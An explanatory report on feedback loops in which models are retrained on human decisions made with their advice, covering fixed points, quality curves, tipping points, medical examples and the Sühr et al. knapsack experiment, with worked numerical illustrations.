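# Feedback loops between people and the models trained on their decisions: when they approach the truth and when they decline

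## What the loop is and what counts as converging to the truth

Organisations often train a machine learning model on their staff's decisions, show the model's suggestions to the same staff, and then train the next model on the decisions staff make with those suggestions. Systems for content moderation, hiring and medical diagnosis can all work this way. This is a feedback loop because each model affects the data used to train the next. Over many rounds, the decisions may move closer to the correct answers or further from them.

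*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) illustrates the loop with a healthcare company that wants to predict diagnoses from patient visits. The company has records of past visits and the diagnoses doctors entered. Some of those diagnoses are wrong, but finding out which ones would take specialists or long follow-up, so the company trains its model on all of them. Doctors then see the model's suggestions when they diagnose new patients, and their diagnoses train the next version. The company also grades each version by how well it matches the doctors, so repeating their mistakes raises a version's score.

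### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, with symptoms much like those of pneumonia. The clot is the *ground truth*, the correct answer to the case whether or not anyone has established it. The doctor's *unaided judgement*, the decision made without seeing any model output, would have been right, because the doctor would have ordered a scan and found the clot. But earlier doctors often wrote "pneumonia" for such symptoms, so the model suggests pneumonia, and the doctor accepts. "Pneumonia" goes into the record and becomes a *proxy label*, a human decision that the company uses in training as if it were the ground truth. The next model is then slightly more likely to suggest pneumonia to the next doctor. One *retraining cycle* consists of deploying a model, collecting the decisions people make with it and training a new model on them.

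The same cycle can also help the patient. A doctor who would have missed the clot sees it suggested, orders the scan, and leaves a better label than they would have left unaided. The company's records contain the case, the suggestion and the decision, but not the true diagnosis. The two stories look alike in these records because the suggestion and the decision agree in both. The records also show when a doctor rejects a suggestion, which is called an *override*, but not whether the override corrected an error or introduced one.

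Sühr and colleagues describe the company's problem as choosing the model that minimises L(M<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t−1</sub>), the average discrepancy between the new model's answers and the diagnoses from the previous cycle. The company would rather minimise L(M<sub>t</sub>, Y\*), the discrepancy from the true diagnoses Y\*, but it does not have Y\*. For simplicity, they assume that the company collects enough data to reduce the discrepancy it can measure to zero. Under that assumption, every model gets a perfect score on the company's own test, however wrong the doctors were.

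Expert opinion is used as ground truth in practice. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers evaluated five diagnostic AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it out. The hospital's own trials also relied on expert opinion. To test a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, managers took the average of two senior radiologists' readings as the truth. The study covers the labels but not the loop, because US regulation at the time did not allow the tools to change after approval, and nobody retrained them in use.

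Sühr and colleagues assume that every case has a correct answer, which is a weak spot in their theory. The assumption seems safe for a suspected breast cancer, since a biopsy or a long enough wait will usually reveal the answer. It is less safe for bone age, because physicians work from different atlases and methods, and further tests add little certainty. Where experts have no agreed standard at all, it is not obvious what would count as the truth for a loop to approach.

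### Three questions about convergence

A *fixed point* is a state that one more retraining cycle leaves unchanged. To see one in numbers, put the quality of a model on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that its answers are as good as the ground truth, and call this quality u. Suppose that doctors who see a model of quality u make decisions of quality 0.4 + 0.5u. (The function that gives the quality of people's decisions for each u is the loop's *quality curve*.) Suppose also *faithful copying*: each new model is exactly as good as the decisions it learned from. Two first models then lead to these sequences:

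- from 0.60: 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.775, and so on towards 0.80
- from 0.80: 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, and so on

The fixed point is 0.80, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.80. When the model copies faithfully, training does not change quality, so any change comes from the doctors.

People who say that a loop "converges" may mean (1) that it settles, so that successive models differ less and less until retraining changes nothing, (2) that it returns to where it was after a disturbance, or (3) that it ends up close to the truth. A loop can do one of these without the others, and people often mistake an argument that establishes one for an argument about another.

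Each cycle in the example halves the distance to 0.80, so the loop settles there from any starting point and recovers from shocks. If a month of careless labels from temporary staff pulls the quality down to 0.70, the next two cycles bring it to 0.75 and then 0.775. A fixed point that the loop returns to in this way is called *attracting*.

However, a loop can have a unique fixed point and still fail to converge to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave machine learning its theory of predictions that influence their own targets. It includes an example in which the model is a single number between −1 and 1, and each retraining moves that number to the end of the range on the opposite side of zero. Zero is the only fixed point, but a model that starts at 0.01 moves to −1, then to 1, and alternates between them forever.

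A loop can be stable and still settle far from the truth. If the doctors' decisions in the example instead have quality 0.1 + 0.5u, a loop that starts with a model of quality 0.60 passes through 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 on its way to 0.20. It settles at the same rate as before and recovers from shocks just as well. But stability helps only when the fixed point is good. Here, a single batch of excellent labels would raise the quality for a few cycles, and then the loop would bring it back down. Sühr and colleagues show that one loop can have several fixed points of unequal quality, and that a company that has reached one of them does not know which.

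How close to the truth a loop needs to settle depends on its use, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting photographs would be unacceptable in oncology. At a minimum, the loop should do as well as people would without the model. A loop that settles at 0.80 has helped if the doctors alone would reach 0.70 and has done harm if they would reach 0.85, and in either case it has settled short of the truth. This comparison requires knowing how the doctors would do alone, which becomes hard to find out once all of them work with the model.

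Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining returns the same model, whereas Sühr and colleagues define stability by the model's quality. Under the second definition, a loop could stay at quality 0.80 while the errors move from one group of patients to another, so a stable average may not reassure a hospital.

### A fixed truth, or an outcome that the prediction changes

A model can change the diagnosis a doctor records, and so the label, but it cannot change whether the patient has a clot at the moment of diagnosis. Many other predictions change the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

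*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the pressure up, so the prediction doesn't come true. In the other, a hospital reserves a scarce life-support treatment for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a transplant patient 9%, the hospital withholds the treatment, and the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

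The data in these cases can't be repaired in the same way as the misdiagnosed clot. The label "pneumonia" was false, and a second expert opinion can correct it. The labels "no low blood pressure" and "died" accurately record what happened, but they mislead the next model because they don't show what would have happened under another treatment. Rereading the chart can't supply that missing outcome.

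Closeness to the truth also means something different when the prediction helps produce the outcome. The model that predicts 0% survival may be perfectly accurate about patients the hospital no longer treats. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, also invented but based on realistic medical assumptions. A cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with a long predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates them better than before deployment. Good agreement with observed outcomes is therefore not evidence that such a loop has ended well.

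It is less clear how strong such effects are in a working hospital, since much of the literature relies on simulation and constructed examples. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital of deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert averts a bad outcome, then used the estimates to set up retraining experiments. Of the rates they tried, 10% of alerts averting a bad outcome fitted the hospital best. Each retraining reduced the model's ability to rank patients by risk by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive retrainings.

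*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) adopts a classification from earlier work. Under it, the diagnostic company has a "model feedback loop", in which the training data depend on decisions that earlier predictions influenced, and the bank has an "outcome feedback loop", in which the decision changes the outcome itself. Real systems do not always fit neatly into one category. A missed clot, left untreated, makes the patient sicker by the next visit, so the truth stays fixed only for the case as it stood when the doctor decided. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a model that wrongly marks intensive-care patients as dying. Doctors then move them to palliative care, and they die. The prediction has changed the medical outcome, but in the paper's equations the ground truth is still the outcome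 the patient would otherwise have had, and the death is a corrupted label, like the false "pneumonia".

From here on, this report mainly covers loops with a fixed truth. Some of the mathematics comes from the study of predictions that change outcomes, but it applies fairly safely to two of the three questions, whether a loop settles and whether it returns after a disturbance. Both depend on how much the next set of labels changes when the model changes. The calculation is the same whether the labels changed because patients' bodies did or because doctors' opinions did. The mathematics does not answer the third question, how close the loop gets to the truth, so Sühr and colleagues had to add a separate measure of quality.

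### How a loop can end

The loop settles whether its fixed point is good or poor. A good fixed point is close to the ground truth and more accurate than unaided judgement, while a poor one is far from the truth and perhaps less accurate than the doctors would have been on their own.

Decline is strictly a temporary stage, because quality has a lowest possible value and must eventually stop falling. Sühr and colleagues prove that if people's final decisions are never better than the model's own answers, whatever the model's quality, then quality never rises from one cycle to the next and stops changing after enough cycles. But reaching that point may take a long time. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, remark that even a large social media platform might deploy only a few dozen new models a year, and a hospital that needs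 fresh regulatory approval for each version will deploy far fewer. A slow decline could then last for as long as the system is in use, so for practical purposes it should count as a final outcome.

Some loops never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that can be read as medicine. Doctors treat a group of patients whenever the predicted risk is one half or more. The treatment always works, and without it everyone falls ill. If the model predicts illness, the doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill. The next model, trained on that result, predicts health, so the doctors treat nobody and everyone falls ill. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no fixed point exists. This happens because the outcome jumps when the predicted risk crosses the threshold. Farina and Perdomo point out that physicians who intervene above a fixed risk create this kind of jump.

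Alternation of this sort looks less likely in a loop with a fixed truth. If the quality of the decisions depends only on the model's quality, and the next model copies that quality, alternation would require doctors to do worse with the better of two models, by enough to swap the two levels at every cycle. A changing environment is a more ordinary cause of movement. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that when conditions repeat periodically, as they might with the seasons, a well-behaved loop approaches a repeating path instead of a single point. When conditions vary arbitrarily, there may be no single point to approach.

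The company can recognize a loop that swings back and forth from its own records, because each model's outputs contradict those of the model before. The other outcomes are much harder to tell apart this way. A loop at rest looks the same at 0.80 as at 0.20. In a loop that is still moving, each model differs somewhat from its predecessor, whether the loop is rising or falling. The company can't use the doctors' diagnoses to distinguish these cases, because the quality of those diagnoses is in doubt.

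## Predicting where a loop will settle from the quality of its first model

Under simple assumptions, the company could predict where its loop is heading from the quality of its first model and the quality of the decisions people make with better and worse models. Sühr and colleagues built their theory on these quantities. The company can't tell from its records where the loop is heading, and measuring either quantity requires the ground truth, so suppose for now that it has paid to establish the ground truth.

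### The quality curve and how to trace a path on it

Sühr and colleagues score answers with a *utility function*, which gives the true answer the highest score and closer answers higher scores than more distant ones. Two answers that are almost equally close get the same score because the company would not care about the difference. The model quality u is a model's average score over many cases, and the *assisted quality* F(u) is the average score of people's final decisions. Sühr and colleagues call the quality curve F the collaborative characteristic function. The difference g(u) = F(u) − u is the *human gain*, which is negative when people's decisions are worse than the suggestions they received.

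On a graph of assisted quality against model quality, doctors who ignore the model produce a flat line at their unaided quality, and doctors who accept every suggestion produce the 45-degree line, F(u) = u. Other curves need not lie between these two, since people with advice sometimes do better or worse than both the model and their unaided selves.

With faithful copying, u<sub>t+1</sub> = F(u<sub>t</sub>). The *learning path* is the resulting sequence of assisted qualities, cycle by cycle. A *stable point* is a value that the path reaches and then keeps for good, so it is always a fixed point. To trace a path on the graph:

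1. Start on the horizontal axis at the quality of the first model.
2. Move vertically to the curve. The height there is the quality of the decisions people make with this model.
3. Move horizontally to the 45-degree line. The horizontal position there is the quality of the next model.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The result is a staircase that climbs where the curve lies above the line and descends where it lies below. Fixed points are where the curve meets the line. People cannot do worse than a model of quality 0 or better than a model of quality 1, so the gain is at least zero at quality 0 and at most zero at quality 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the line at least once, and may meet it several times.

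### When people never lower the quality, or never raise it

Sühr and colleagues prove two propositions about the staircase. The one they call Collaborative Improvement assumes that people's decisions are at least as good as the model's answers, whatever the model. The proof is short:

1. A model of quality u<sub>t</sub> leads to decisions of quality u<sub>t</sub> or better.
2. The next model copies those decisions, so its quality is also u<sub>t</sub> or better. The path never falls.
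3. Quality cannot exceed 1.
4. Since the utility function ignores very small differences, every rise has some minimum size. If that is 0.01 and the first model has quality 0.60, there is room for at most 40 rises.
5. After the last rise the path cannot fall either, so it stays where it is.

The proof of Collaborative Harm, the result for people who never improve on the model, uses the same argument in reverse, with a lower bound on quality instead of an upper bound.

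Assuming a minimum step simplifies the argument. An average over thousands of cases can change by tiny amounts, so the path may keep rising forever in ever smaller steps. It still approaches a limit, because every rising sequence with a ceiling does. If the curve is continuous, that limit is a fixed point.

Neither proposition implies that the stopping place is good. If doctors accept every suggestion, both propositions apply, and a loop whose first model has quality 0.30 stays at 0.30. If the curve instead touches the 45-degree line at 0.50 and lies above it everywhere else, a loop that starts at 0.40 climbs towards 0.50 but never passes it, even though people would improve on any model slightly better than that. Under the harm proposition, a loop might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, a decline that few companies would mind.

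The conditions are also demanding, because they must hold for every model the company might deploy. Sühr and colleagues expect that a real curve can lie above the line in some places and below it in others. In that case, predicting where the loop will settle requires knowing which fixed points attract it.

### The slope test

The test depends on how steep the curve is where it meets the line. *Recursive Methods*, a set of lecture slides on dynamic optimisation, derives it from a linear approximation. Close to a fixed point u\*, a smooth curve is almost a straight line with slope F′(u\*), so

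u<sub>t+1</sub> − u\* ≈ F′(u\*) × (u<sub>t</sub> − u\*).

Each cycle multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the loop approaches the fixed point. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows. A slope of 0.5 halves the distance in one cycle, while a slope of 0.9 takes almost seven cycles to do the same. With a negative slope, the loop jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other. At exactly 1 or −1, the approximation isn't enough to determine whether the distance shrinks or grows.

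A fixed point with a slope above 1 is a *tipping point*. Just above it, people's decisions are better than the model and the loop rises, while just below it, their decisions are worse and the loop falls.

The test is local, so it covers only starting points near enough to the fixed point. QuantEcon's *Dynamics in One Dimension*, an online lecture, illustrates this limitation with the function x². If the quality curve is F(u) = u², its fixed points are 0 and 1, where its slopes are 0 and 2. A perfect model would stay perfect, but a first model of quality 0.99 would be followed by models of quality 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, and the eighth model would be down to 0.28. So even when the truth is a fixed point, a loop may reach it only by starting there.

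If the curve is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, it has one fixed point, and the loop approaches that point from any start. Hardt proves the corresponding result for predictions, where the first model's influence decays geometrically if feedback is linear and its strength is less than one. The first model can matter in the long run only if the curve bends.

### An illustration with a tipping point

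The following curve is invented. It joins the points (0.50, 0.55), (0.65, 0.625), (0.85, 0.875) and (1.00, 0.95) with straight lines, and it has one fixed point on each piece:

| Range of u | F(u) | Slope | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.30 + 0.5u | 0.5 | 0.60, attracting |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 1.25u − 0.1875 | 1.25 | 0.75, tipping point |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.45 + 0.5u | 0.5 | 0.90, attracting |

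Take two possible first models, one of quality 0.78 and one of quality 0.72. Both are 0.03 away from the tipping point, and at first each cycle increases that distance by a quarter:

| Model | Starting at 0.78 | Starting at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.7800 | 0.7200 |
| 2nd | 0.7875 | 0.7125 |
| 3rd | 0.7969 | 0.7031 |
| 4th | 0.8086 | 0.6914 |
| 6th | 0.8416 | 0.6584 |
| 8th | 0.8822 | 0.6178 |
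| 10th | 0.8956 | 0.6044 |

The initial difference of 0.06 grows to almost 0.30. The staff, the training method and the curve are the same in both columns.

Now suppose that unaided people score 0.70. The model of quality 0.72 is better than they are, but it still starts a decline that ends well below what they could do alone. An early trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't would miss this, because people with the model score 0.7125 in the first cycle and 0.703 in the second. Their scores do not fall below 0.70 until the third cycle. Comparing people's decisions with the model's own answers instead predicts the direction from the first cycle. Here the gain is 0.7125 − 0.72 = −0.0075, so the next model will be worse.

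Advice from a model can easily make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the model alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But the stronger of the two models, GPT-4o, was more accurate alone than the people it advised, who gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Nobody retrained GPT-4o on those answers, but a successor that copied them faithfully would have been less accurate than GPT-4o.

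The broader evidence doesn't settle whether the gain is positive or negative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI do not outperform the better of the two working alone. If the AI is better alone, falling short of it means a negative gain. If the people are better alone, their decisions with AI can fall short of their unaided standard and still be better than the model's, in which case the loop rises. A reanalysis of the same literature, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether their answers had been right, which staff cannot learn from a loop that never measures the truth.

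### What could bend the curve

For yes-or-no decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for assisted accuracy that can serve as a quality curve. Let h be people's unaided accuracy. Let r be the rate at which people who are wrong switch to the model's right answer, and f the rate at which people who are right switch to its wrong answer. If people and model err independently, and people keep their answer whenever the model agrees, then

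F(u) = h(1 − f) + [h × f + (1 − h) × r] × u.

With h, r and f fixed, this is a straight line. Its slope is a weighted average of f and r, so it is below 1 unless people always switch. Such a loop has a single attracting fixed point and no tipping point, so the first model affects only how long the loop takes to reach that point.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. The pooled figures imply an unaided accuracy of about 69%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives F(u) = 0.552 + 0.243u, with a fixed point at about 0.73. The AI systems in the datasets averaged 77% accuracy, so a loop that started with them would lose accuracy but still settle slightly above unaided people. This calculation is rough because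 it mixes very different tasks and assumes that people would treat a better or worse model in the same way.

A tipping point would require that last assumption to be false. On the invented curve, a model of quality 0.65 leads to decisions of quality 0.625, below both the model and unaided people, while a model of quality 0.85 leads to decisions better than both. If people's own skill stayed the same, they would have to be much better at telling right advice from wrong when the model is good. A good model's rare mistakes might stand out, for example, but a curve with this shape should not be assumed without evidence.

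Changes in people's skill could also produce two outcomes. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when they leave tasks to an AI. If they delegate a fixed share of tasks, their skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. If they delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, they move toward either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, depending on both their initial skill and their initial reliance on the AI. The AI in this model never changes, so the result does not cover retraining. In a retraining loop, the same changes in skill would raise or lower the quality curve over time, and the quality of the first model would not be enough to tell which way the loop will go.

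A curve may also dip, so that a better model leads to worse decisions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a decision maker who sees advice and then chooses how much effort to put into gathering more information. In their example, a patient is at low risk, severely ill, or in a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Advice can leave the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the final decision. The doctor is perfectly rational and saves effort by skipping them, but the decisions are worse on average than with no advice. Whenever such harm is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that makes decision quality first fall and then recover. During the recovery, the curve might be steep enough to cross the 45-degree line upwards. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality in this way when there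 are only two possible conditions.

Kong and colleagues find a different cause of dips, which operates even in yes-or-no decisions. People may treat the model's evidence as new when they already have most of it, and so count it twice. For example, a person who is right 76% of the time might get advice based entirely on evidence they already hold. By the paper's formula, the person's accuracy falls to just under 75% as the model improves from chance to 66% accuracy, then climbs back to 76%. A dip this shallow stays above the 45-degree line, so it would not start a decline by itself.

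### How far the prediction survives when its assumptions fail

**Faithful copying.** Sühr and colleagues discuss imperfect learning in an appendix and describe it as tilting the 45-degree line. If each new model is somewhat worse than the decisions it learned from, the line becomes steeper, and people have to add more just to keep the quality level. If the new model is better than its labels, perhaps because training averages out scattered mistakes, the line becomes flatter. The authors conclude that the loop still reaches a stable point. That is true of the cases they consider, but the stable point can be a very different one. On the invented curve, the fixed points move as follows when each model keeps a given percentage of the quality of its labels:

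| Quality kept | Lower fixed point | Tipping point | Upper fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102% | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.937 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 98% | 0.576 | 0.817 | 0.865 |
| 97% | 0.565 | none | none |

With a loss of 2% per cycle, a loop whose first model has quality 0.78 declines instead of improving. At 3%, the curve no longer reaches the tilted line at the upper end, and every loop settles at 0.565, whatever the quality of its first model. The decline may take a long time to show. With a 3% loss, a loop that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.854 by the fourth model but only to 0.841 by the tenth, so it appears to be settling. A company that retrained twice a year would see several years of this apparent stability before the decline sped up, taking quality below 0.70 by the twenty-third model.

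For simplicity, Sühr and colleagues assume that each model is trained only on decisions from the latest cycle, though they note that their setting can include older data. Suppose instead that the company trains on the decisions from all cycles so far, in equal amounts, and that the new model's quality is the average quality of those decisions. Then u<sub>t+1</sub> = u<sub>t</sub> + g(u<sub>t</sub>)/t. The fixed points and the direction of movement on either side of the tipping point stay the same, but the steps are smaller. After twenty cycles, each step is a twentieth of the size it would have been with only the latest data.

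Records of unaided decisions have a different effect if they make up a constant share of the training data. If a tenth of every training set consists of old, unaided decisions of quality 0.70, the tipping point on the invented curve rises to 0.79, and the model of quality 0.78 declines. If the share is a fifth, the tipping point and the upper fixed point both disappear, and the loop settles at 0.63 whatever the quality of the first model.

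*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a loop in which users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, the next model trains on those picks, and users' tastes drift towards what they see. Training on the picks alone gives many possible end states, and an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely. With enough fixed reference data mixed in, the loop approaches the same end state from any starting point. That setting has no ground truth. In a loop that does have one, a single end state is desirable only if the reference data are good enough to place it close to the truth.

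Sühr and colleagues define the curve as a function of both the model and its quality, because people may react differently to two equally good models. They then drop the model from the notation, so the curve is written as if it depended on quality alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) supports their initial concern by showing that a less accurate AI can even help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

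The two propositions hold even if equally good models get different reactions. They assume that people never lower the quality of any model, or never raise it. The quality may therefore pause and then change again, but it can only move in one direction and is bounded.

Predictions are less reliable near a tipping point. Suppose that assisted quality varies by up to 0.01 in either direction among models of equal quality. Near the tipping point on the invented curve, the gain is 0.25 × (u − 0.75), which is smaller than 0.01 in size for any model between 0.71 and 0.79. Within that range, which includes both first models in the illustration, quality could rise or fall at the next step, and the curve cannot reliably predict which.

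### Choosing the first model

Companies usually train the first model on decisions that staff made before there was a model. If the model copies those decisions faithfully, its quality equals that of unaided staff. In the illustration this is 0.70, which is below the tipping point, so a loop started this way settles at 0.60.

For yes-or-no decisions, comparing two rates shows whether accuracy will rise or fall from the ordinary start. If the model and the staff are equally accurate, the cases in which only the model is right are as common as those in which only the staff member is right. The combined decisions are therefore more accurate than either's own if people switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice (r > f), even when the model and the staff share many of their errors. Berger and colleagues' pooled rates, 34% and 20%, would meet this condition. However, a model trained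 on the staff's own decisions may make mistakes that look right to them, which would bring the two rates closer together.

Beating unaided people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a first model to be good. If unaided people scored 0.80 on the same curve, a first model of quality 0.78 would be worse than them, but the loop would still settle at 0.90. The knapsack experiment by Sühr and colleagues suggests a real case in which the loop would settle slightly above human performance even if the first model were well below it.

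When a loop has a tipping point, paying for better labels can also have a lasting benefit. In a loop with a single attracting fixed point, the benefit of one excellent batch fades within a few cycles. But if careful checking of the first training set raises the first model from 0.72 to 0.78, past the tipping point, the loop keeps the benefit and adds to it. A 2% loss in training could move the tipping point above 0.78, so it would be wise to aim higher. Aiming higher may have a drawback, since Huang and Vishnoi find that a more capable AI enlarges the set of starting points from which people end up with low skill.

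A loop that has settled at a high level can still be pushed into decline at any time while it runs. If it has settled at 0.90 and one very bad batch of labels lowers it to 0.74, it does not recover, and ordinary retraining lowers it further, to 0.60.

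## Estimating the quality curve with real people: the knapsack experiment

Measuring a quality curve requires a task with known correct answers and groups of people who solve it with help from models of different quality. Sühr and colleagues ran such an experiment online with 1,408 participants, using a puzzle called the knapsack problem.

### The task and the procedure

In the *knapsack problem*, a person has a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The experiment used 18 items, which gives 262,144 possible selections. A computer can find the best one quickly, but people find it hard. These problems were especially hard because Sühr and colleagues generated them so that heavier items were almost always more valuable, and few items stood out as having a high value for their weight.

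The puzzle resembles diagnosis in the ways that matter for the loop, because people can fall short of the best answer without knowing it and a model can learn to imitate their choices. But the researchers can score every answer very easily, which a hospital can't do with diagnoses. The score is the value packed divided by the best possible value, so a selection worth 450 when the best is worth 500 scores 0.90. Packing items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 0.60, so 0.60 is a more realistic bottom of the scale than 0.

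The procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers trained six models, with mean quality 0.717, 0.800, 0.844, 0.884, 0.899 and 0.920. Training rewarded a model for choosing the same items as an example solution, not for packing more value, because a company without the ground truth could only do the former.
2. They recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and gave them a tutorial and two practice problems with feedback.
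3. They assigned participants at random to one of the six models or to a control group with no model, all on the same pay. Other groups, also without a model, received different bonuses.
4. Each participant solved 10 problems, with three minutes for each. The screen displayed the value of the participant's current selection and the value of the model's suggestion, but participants did not learn how close they had come to the optimum until the end.

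The researchers excluded 119 people who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289.

Larger bonuses did not detectably improve people's solutions. Participants earned £2 for averaging at least 70% of the optimum, plus nothing, 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above that. At the highest rate, a person who averaged 90% tripled their pay. The four groups averaged between 88.6% and 90.0%, with no significant differences between them. These groups had no model to help them, so the result doesn't show whether higher pay would make people check a model's suggestions more carefully.

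### How people did with better and worse models

People with the weakest model scored 89.4% on average, against 90.9% in the control group, and people with the best model scored 92.6%. The paper also compares each group with the control group after adjusting for the time participants spent on each problem:

| Model quality | Participants | Difference from control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.717 | 64 | −1.3 |
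| 0.800 | 78 | +0.1 |
| 0.844 | 194 | +0.5 |
| 0.884 | 179 | +1.5 |
| 0.899 | 70 | +2.5 |
| 0.920 | 191 | +2.1 |

It is unclear whether the weakest model did any harm. Without the adjustment, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 15% of the time if the model had no effect (p = 0.147). With the adjustment, the harm is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but this result is doubtful. The adjusted analysis has a standard error of 0.44 points, compared with about 1.0 implied by the unadjusted figures. Time and model together explain only about 7% of the variation in scores, which seems too little to account for so much extra precision.

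The human gain is much clearer. With the weakest model, people's answers were 17.5 points better than the suggestions they received. The gain shrank as the models improved, and with the best model it was 0.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.46). So a loop that started with the weakest model would improve, even if that model made people's answers slightly worse than they would have been without it.

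### Where the loop would settle

The published averages allow a rough calculation. A straight line through the two end points, (0.717, 0.894) and (0.920, 0.926), has a slope of about 0.16:

F(u) = 0.781 + 0.158u.

With faithful copying, the fixed point is 0.781/(1 − 0.158), or about 0.93. A loop that starts with the weakest model reaches 0.894 after one retraining and 0.922 after two. The initial gap of 20 points between the weakest and the best model shrinks to about 3 points after one retraining and half a point after two. In this task, then, a poor first model would delay the company by a cycle or two but would not change the final result.

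Sühr and colleagues place the stable point at 92%, the quality of their best model, because they could detect no gain there. The p-value of 0.46 implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the true gain with that model could plausibly be between −0.8 and +1.8 points. Assuming the same slope, the stable point would lie between 91% and 94%. The bottom of that range is no better than the control group's performance without a model.

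The answer also depends on how the company scores quality. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues count only exactly optimal selections as correct. Unaided people found the optimum about 20% of the time, and the three weakest models almost never did. On this measure, people improved significantly on all six models, so the curve has no fixed point in the tested range. A company that looked at average value would conclude that quality had stopped improving at 0.92, even though the share of optimal selections was still rising.

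### Submitting the better of two answers

Participants could have done better without becoming more skilled at packing, because they could see the values of their own selection and the model's and submit the higher one. Suppose a participant's own selections score 0.97 and 0.85 on two problems, and the model scores 0.92 on both. The participant would average 0.91 by always submitting their own selection, 0.92 by always accepting the model's, and 0.945 by submitting the better one each time.

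Sühr and colleagues calculated how this *best-of-two rule* would have changed the real answers. It raises the curve, especially where the models are good. Participants followed good models more often than poor ones, but when they rejected a good model's suggestion, their own selection was more likely to be worse than the suggestion. The loss from rejecting better suggestions was therefore largest near the fixed point, where it matters most for the final result. With the rule, the loop would settle above 92%.

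The rule also prevents decline under faithful copying, since the better of two answers is never worse than the suggestion. The loop would keep improving as long as people sometimes beat the model, even if they usually lost to it. However, the calculation assumes that people would pack just as carefully if software submitted the better answer for them. The rule also works only when someone can rank two answers without knowing the best one, as a dispatcher can by comparing the lengths of two delivery routes. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses has no such total to compare.

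### What separates the experiment from a working loop

All six models in the experiment were trained on optimal solutions rather than on earlier participants' answers. The budget was limited, and training each group's model on the previous group's answers would have meant running the study one group at a time. The measured gain could be too high as a result, because a model that imitates people will tend to repeat their typical mistakes, and people may be less likely to notice those than the mistakes of a model trained on optimal solutions.

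The experiment also showed no decline. Sühr and colleagues tested no model below 0.717, so a second, lower fixed point remains possible. It seems unlikely in this task, because people advised by a model of quality 0.60, for example, would have to score 0.60 or less, even though people without advice score above 0.90. Decline is more plausible for high-quality models. If the straight line extended to a perfect model, people advised by that model would make decisions of quality 0.94, and its successor would be 6 points worse.

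The knapsack experiment does not seem to have been independently replicated. *Towards Equilibrium in Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 preprint, should not count as a replication, because it reports a knapsack study with the same number of participants as the original. Sühr and colleagues' institute lists the original paper as submitted, not published.

### Evidence from other tasks

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to providing a second quality curve, and it includes the strong models that the knapsack experiment lacks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none, and experts graded the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without a model averaged 3.52. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, and the strongest scored about 5 to 6. But people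 who used a model averaged about 4.35 regardless of which one they had.

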